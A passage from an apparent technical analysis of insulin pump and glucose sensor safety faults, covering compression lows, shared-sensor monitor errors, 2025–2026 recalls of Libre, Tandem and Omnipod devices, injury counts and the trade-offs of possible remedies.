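Bequette and colleagues describe an algorithm that detected 88.34 percent of pressure events in 1,125 nights of outpatient data. Their review doesn't give the number of events, so a nightly rate can't be calculated from this figure. It also omits how often the algorithm misclassified a real fall as a pressure event, which matters more for safety.

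The algorithm uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with a running prediction. The filter predicts glucose every minute and updates the prediction when a sensor reading arrives, typically every five minutes. A pressure event generally starts when the readings fall faster than is physiologically plausible. It ends at least 15 minutes later, as their rebound slows.

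A limit on the rate of change can miss a slower false fall that still stops the pump. If the software treats any fall faster than 3 mg/dL a minute as false, it would accept a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute caused by pressure on the sensor. Starting from 120 mg/dL, that fall would trigger a suspension, because 1.4 mg/dL a minute is enough for Basal-IQ to project a value below 80. Lowering the limit to 2 would catch more of these events, but it could also reject real falls, because glucose can drop that fast.

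The two kinds of error differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose a patient has 20 compression lows and 10 real falls over several months. Software that detects 88 percent of compression lows would prevent about 18 unnecessary suspensions. If it also misclassified one of the real falls as a compression low, the pump would keep delivering insulin while the patient became hypoglycemic. That one episode could easily do more harm than the 18 mild highs the suspensions would have caused.

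Timing also limits the algorithm. The rebound is good evidence that the low was false, but it comes after the suspension has already taken effect. The algorithm may therefore be most useful at the end of the event, when it can stop the controller from treating the rebound as a meal.

### When the controller and monitor share a false reading

A runtime safety monitor that reads the same sensor as the controller can worsen the effects of a compression low. Suppose the sensor falsely reads 65 mg/dL and the controller correctly keeps delivering basal insulin. With a low-glucose threshold of 70 mg/dL, the twelve-rule monitor would replace the correct dose with zero.

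Agreement between the controller and the monitor is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share a sensor. Suppose each makes a serious error on one night in 50. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one night in 2,500. If half of each one's errors came from the sensor, both would be wrong on about one night in 100. A better monitor algorithm would barely change that figure. The monitor needs other information, and KnowSafe's comparison of readings with predictions is one attempt to provide it.

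A falsely high reading is more dangerous because it can keep both the controller and the suspension rule from detecting a real low. In an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors, the FDA warned that a small number gave incorrect high readings that could lead to severe hypoglycemia. In a closed loop, this fault could cause the controller to add insulin while the suspension rule stayed inactive.

The pump's software can also turn accurate readings into a false input. An FDA recall record describes a defect in version 7.9 of the software for Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps, when used with Control-IQ+. If the connection to the sensor lapsed and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software could estimate the trend across the gap incorrectly. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. For example, if the last reading before a 30-minute gap is 270 mg/dL and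 the first one after it is 240, glucose has fallen by 1 mg/dL a minute. Software that computed a rise could add insulin when glucose was already falling. Checking each reading separately would not catch this error, so the monitor would have to calculate the trend itself.

### FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read too low

On November 24, 2025, Abbott announced a correction for certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because some gave readings below the true glucose level. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault. Fifty-seven of the severe events and none of the deaths occurred in the United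 States.

FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of January 7, 2026. The agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, on February 4.

Abbott has given two accounts of how the fault was discovered. Its press release credits internal testing, while *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, a web page for customers, credits reports from users. Both can be true if the reports led to the tests. In that case, the factory's checks missed the fault, and it was discovered only after patients had worn the sensors.

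Neither Abbott nor the FDA links any reported injury or death to automated insulin delivery. Both describe harm resulting from patients' own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin. The FDA notice mentions connected insulin delivery devices only to explain where their users can find a sensor's serial number. The notices don't describe individual cases, so they don't rule out a role for automated delivery.

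A sensor that reads low for days presents a monitor with a different problem from one that reads low for an hour. If the sensor consistently read 40 mg/dL too low, a closed loop with a target of 120 mg/dL would hold true glucose at 160. If it read 140 mg/dL too low, a true glucose of 200 would appear as 60, and the pump might deliver no insulin. A limit on the rate of change would catch neither error, since the readings need not fall suddenly. The 670G's request for a fingerstick after 2.5 hours of minimum insulin delivery is better suited to this fault, provided the patient responds.

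### A speaker fault that stops insulin

Tandem's t:slim X2 pump tests its speaker by measuring the current through it. If the current is outside the expected range, the software declares a fault called Malfunction 16. A wiring problem in some speakers made this fault more common, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2025), a letter to customers dated July 22. When the fault occurs, the pump stops delivering insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor and the phone app. The patient needs a replacement pump and, until it arrives, another way to take insulin. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists pumps with Basal-IQ and Control-IQ among the affected models.

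Stopping is the right first response to a fault that could cause an overdose. A motor that ran out of control could deliver a dangerous dose within minutes, while a patient can usually go without new insulin for an hour or two. The danger grows as the insulin already delivered wears off. For the example patient, starting at 120 mg/dL, the four-hour model gives these values:

| Time since the pump stopped | Insulin effect remaining | Glucose (mg/dL) |
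|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 126 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 145 |
| 4 hours | None | 220 |
| 8 hours | None | 420 |

The model is crude, especially at high glucose, but the pattern shows why the same response can be safe at first and dangerous by morning. A patient who sleeps through a fault at 11 p.m. has no insulin left by 3 a.m. and is at risk of ketoacidosis. A low-glucose suspension normally ends within two hours, but Malfunction 16 has no such limit.

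A broken speaker doesn't affect the dose a pump delivers. The pump may be designed to stop anyway because it can no longer sound an alarm for a blockage or low blood glucose. It could instead continue at the preset basal rate, vibrate and alert the user's phone. The user might miss a later alarm, but only if a second problem occurred, whereas stopping withholds insulin every time the speaker fails.

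Tandem planned a software update to detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. It also told users to turn on notifications in its phone app. The fault breaks the pump's connection to that app, so notifications help only if the warning gets through first or the app alerts users when the connection drops. Tandem also advised using the app from Dexcom, the sensor's maker, for glucose alerts. This is more robust because that app can warn of rising glucose without the pump.

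The speaker fault was a real hardware problem, but the self-test in the smaller Tandem Mobi could report a fault that didn't exist. The FDA notice for that pump, also titled *Insulin Pump Correction*, describes software that measures the current through the vibration motor. The software could misread a working motor as failed and declare Malfunction 12, which also stopped insulin delivery and made the pump inoperable. Tandem wrote to customers on October 6, 2025, and offered a software update. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 pumps were affected.

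Vibration is a sensible backup for a speaker, but each additional alert device needs its own self-test. If any failed test stops the pump, the backup becomes another possible cause of interrupted insulin delivery.

### Blockage alarms and leaks in 2026

A November 2026 recall of Tandem's Mobi insulin pump concerns false alarms for a blocked insulin line. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump detects a blockage where none exists and suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. Tandem recommended removing certain pumps from use and issued new instructions for the others.

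Suspending insulin delivery does the patient little further harm if the line is blocked, but after a false alarm it causes the interruption that the alarm is meant to detect. At a rate of 1 unit per hour, a patient who responds within five minutes misses less than 0.1 units, while one who sleeps through the alarm for six hours misses 6 units.

Frequent false alarms may also make users less likely to respond quickly, which would make a fallback that waits for them less safe. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases*, a 2026 review, identifies false low readings from pressure on the sensor as a cause of alarm fatigue, in which people respond less reliably after too many alerts. The review covers patients with other diseases, but insulin users hear similar alarms at night.

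Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that some pods may have a small tear in the tube just above the skin, where insulin can leak out. The 2026 notice, which is separate from a March correction for certain Omnipod 5 pods, covers both Omnipod 5, which automates delivery, and older models that don't. An automated system would count the leaked insulin as delivered and overestimate insulin on board, as it would with a failed infusion set.

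### Why the injury counts are not rates

| Device and fault | Devices covered | Reported harm | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 and 3 Plus, false low readings | About 3 million in the US | 860 serious injuries | 7 | FDA, Abbott |
| t:slim X2, speaker fault | Not given | 59 injuries | 0 | Tandem Diabetes Care |
| Mobi, false vibration-motor fault | More than 17,700 | 4 serious injuries | 0 | FDA, Fierce Biotech |
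| Mobi, false blockage alarms | Not given | 1,248 serious injuries | 0 | Newsroom America |
| Omnipod, torn tube | About 7 million | 24 serious adverse events | 0 | Fierce Biotech |

Dividing the injuries by the number of devices does not give a reliable injury rate, because the two columns often cover different groups. The 860 Libre injuries were probably counted worldwide, while the 3 million sensors are only those in the United States. Many of the sensors and pods had not reached a patient when the companies issued their notices, and only some of those in use had the fault.

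Even if both counts covered the same group, dividing them would not give a true event rate. Abbott's 57 severe events in the United States and roughly 1.5 million used or expired sensors would give one event per 26,000 sensors. If each sensor was worn for two weeks, total use would be about 57,500 years. If serious glucose emergencies unrelated to the fault occurred once per 100 years of use, about 575 would have happened in that time, ten times the number of reports. The reports could therefore include some of these emergencies and still miss most of those the fault caused.

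Counts also depend on which category of event is used. For the t:slim X2, Tandem Diabetes Care counts 700 adverse events but only 59 injuries. Publicity can also increase a count, because people may report older events after hearing about a recall. Abbott's worldwide figure of 736 severe events and the FDA's figure of 860 serious injuries are only six weeks apart, so some of the difference may reflect late reports or different categories rather than new injuries.

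False blockage alarms have the largest injury count in the table, at 1,248, but they aren't necessarily the most dangerous fault. Patients can see and report an alarm message, but they may not notice a sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too low.

It is also harder to show that a fault caused harm than to explain how it could. The software is designed to stop insulin when Malfunction 16 occurs, but whether this caused a particular hospital stay depends on how long the patient went without insulin and whether they were ill or had missed a mealtime dose. Researchers could use pump logs to determine how long insulin was stopped. For the Libre sensors, they could test returned sensors against blood glucose, or compare emergencies among people who wore affected and unaffected lots during the same weeks.

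### What the remedies cost

A second sensor on another part of the body would help identify many compression lows as false, because the patient is unlikely to lie on both sensors at once. The designers would have to decide what the pump does when the two disagree. Suppose each sensor reads falsely low on 10 percent of nights and misses 5 percent of real lows, independently of the other. If the pump suspends only when both read low, false suspensions fall to 1 percent of nights, but missed lows rise to almost 10 percent. If either sensor can trigger a suspension, missed lows fall to 0.25 percent, but false suspensions rise to 19 percent of nights.

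Two sensors' errors are not always independent. Sensors from the same faulty production line could both read low. The *Metabolic Phenotyping* review notes that paracetamol, high-dose vitamin C and salicylic acid can distort some sensors' readings, and two sensors of the same type could react the same way. Wearing a second sensor would also add to the physical burden. According to the review of glycogen storage diseases, 20 to 60 percent of sensor users have pain, itching or redness where they wear the device. Many patients already struggle to afford one sensor.

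Plausibility checks need no extra hardware, but as the earlier examples show, they can mistake a real fall in glucose for a false one. More context would help, since a sudden fall is more suspicious if the patient is asleep and has little insulin on board. Bequette and colleagues note that a controller can infer sleep from an accelerometer. Insulin on board is a less reliable check after a manual injection that the pump hasn't recorded, because a fast fall may well be real then.

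A time limit on suspension reduces the harm from a false reading even if the software never recognizes the error. For the example patient, a 30-minute limit caps the eventual glucose rise at 25 mg/dL, compared with 100 mg/dL for a two-hour limit. If the low is real, however, the shorter limit restarts insulin while the patient may still need the suspension. The software should also limit total suspension time over several hours, because three separate one-hour suspensions in a restless night withhold 3 units, enough to raise this patient's glucose by 150 mg/dL.

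A fingerstick measures glucose independently of the sensor. Abbott and the FDA advise patients to use a meter when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but that advice is of little use to someone who is asleep or can no longer feel hypoglycemia. A pump that required a fingerstick before every suspension would delay treatment of real lows, and if compression lows occurred on one night in ten, it would wake the patient for them about 36 times a year. Meters can also be wrong. Bequette and colleagues mention test strip errors and unwashed hands, and sugar on a finger could make a real low look like a false one.

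The least disruptive combination is probably for the pump to stop for 30 minutes after a sudden drop in glucose readings during sleep, and to request a fingerstick only if the readings stay low. If they then jump back up, the pump could withhold extra insulin for the next half hour. That delay would let glucose rise further if the patient had woken up and eaten, but a late correction is usually safer than giving insulin for a meal the patient didn't eat.
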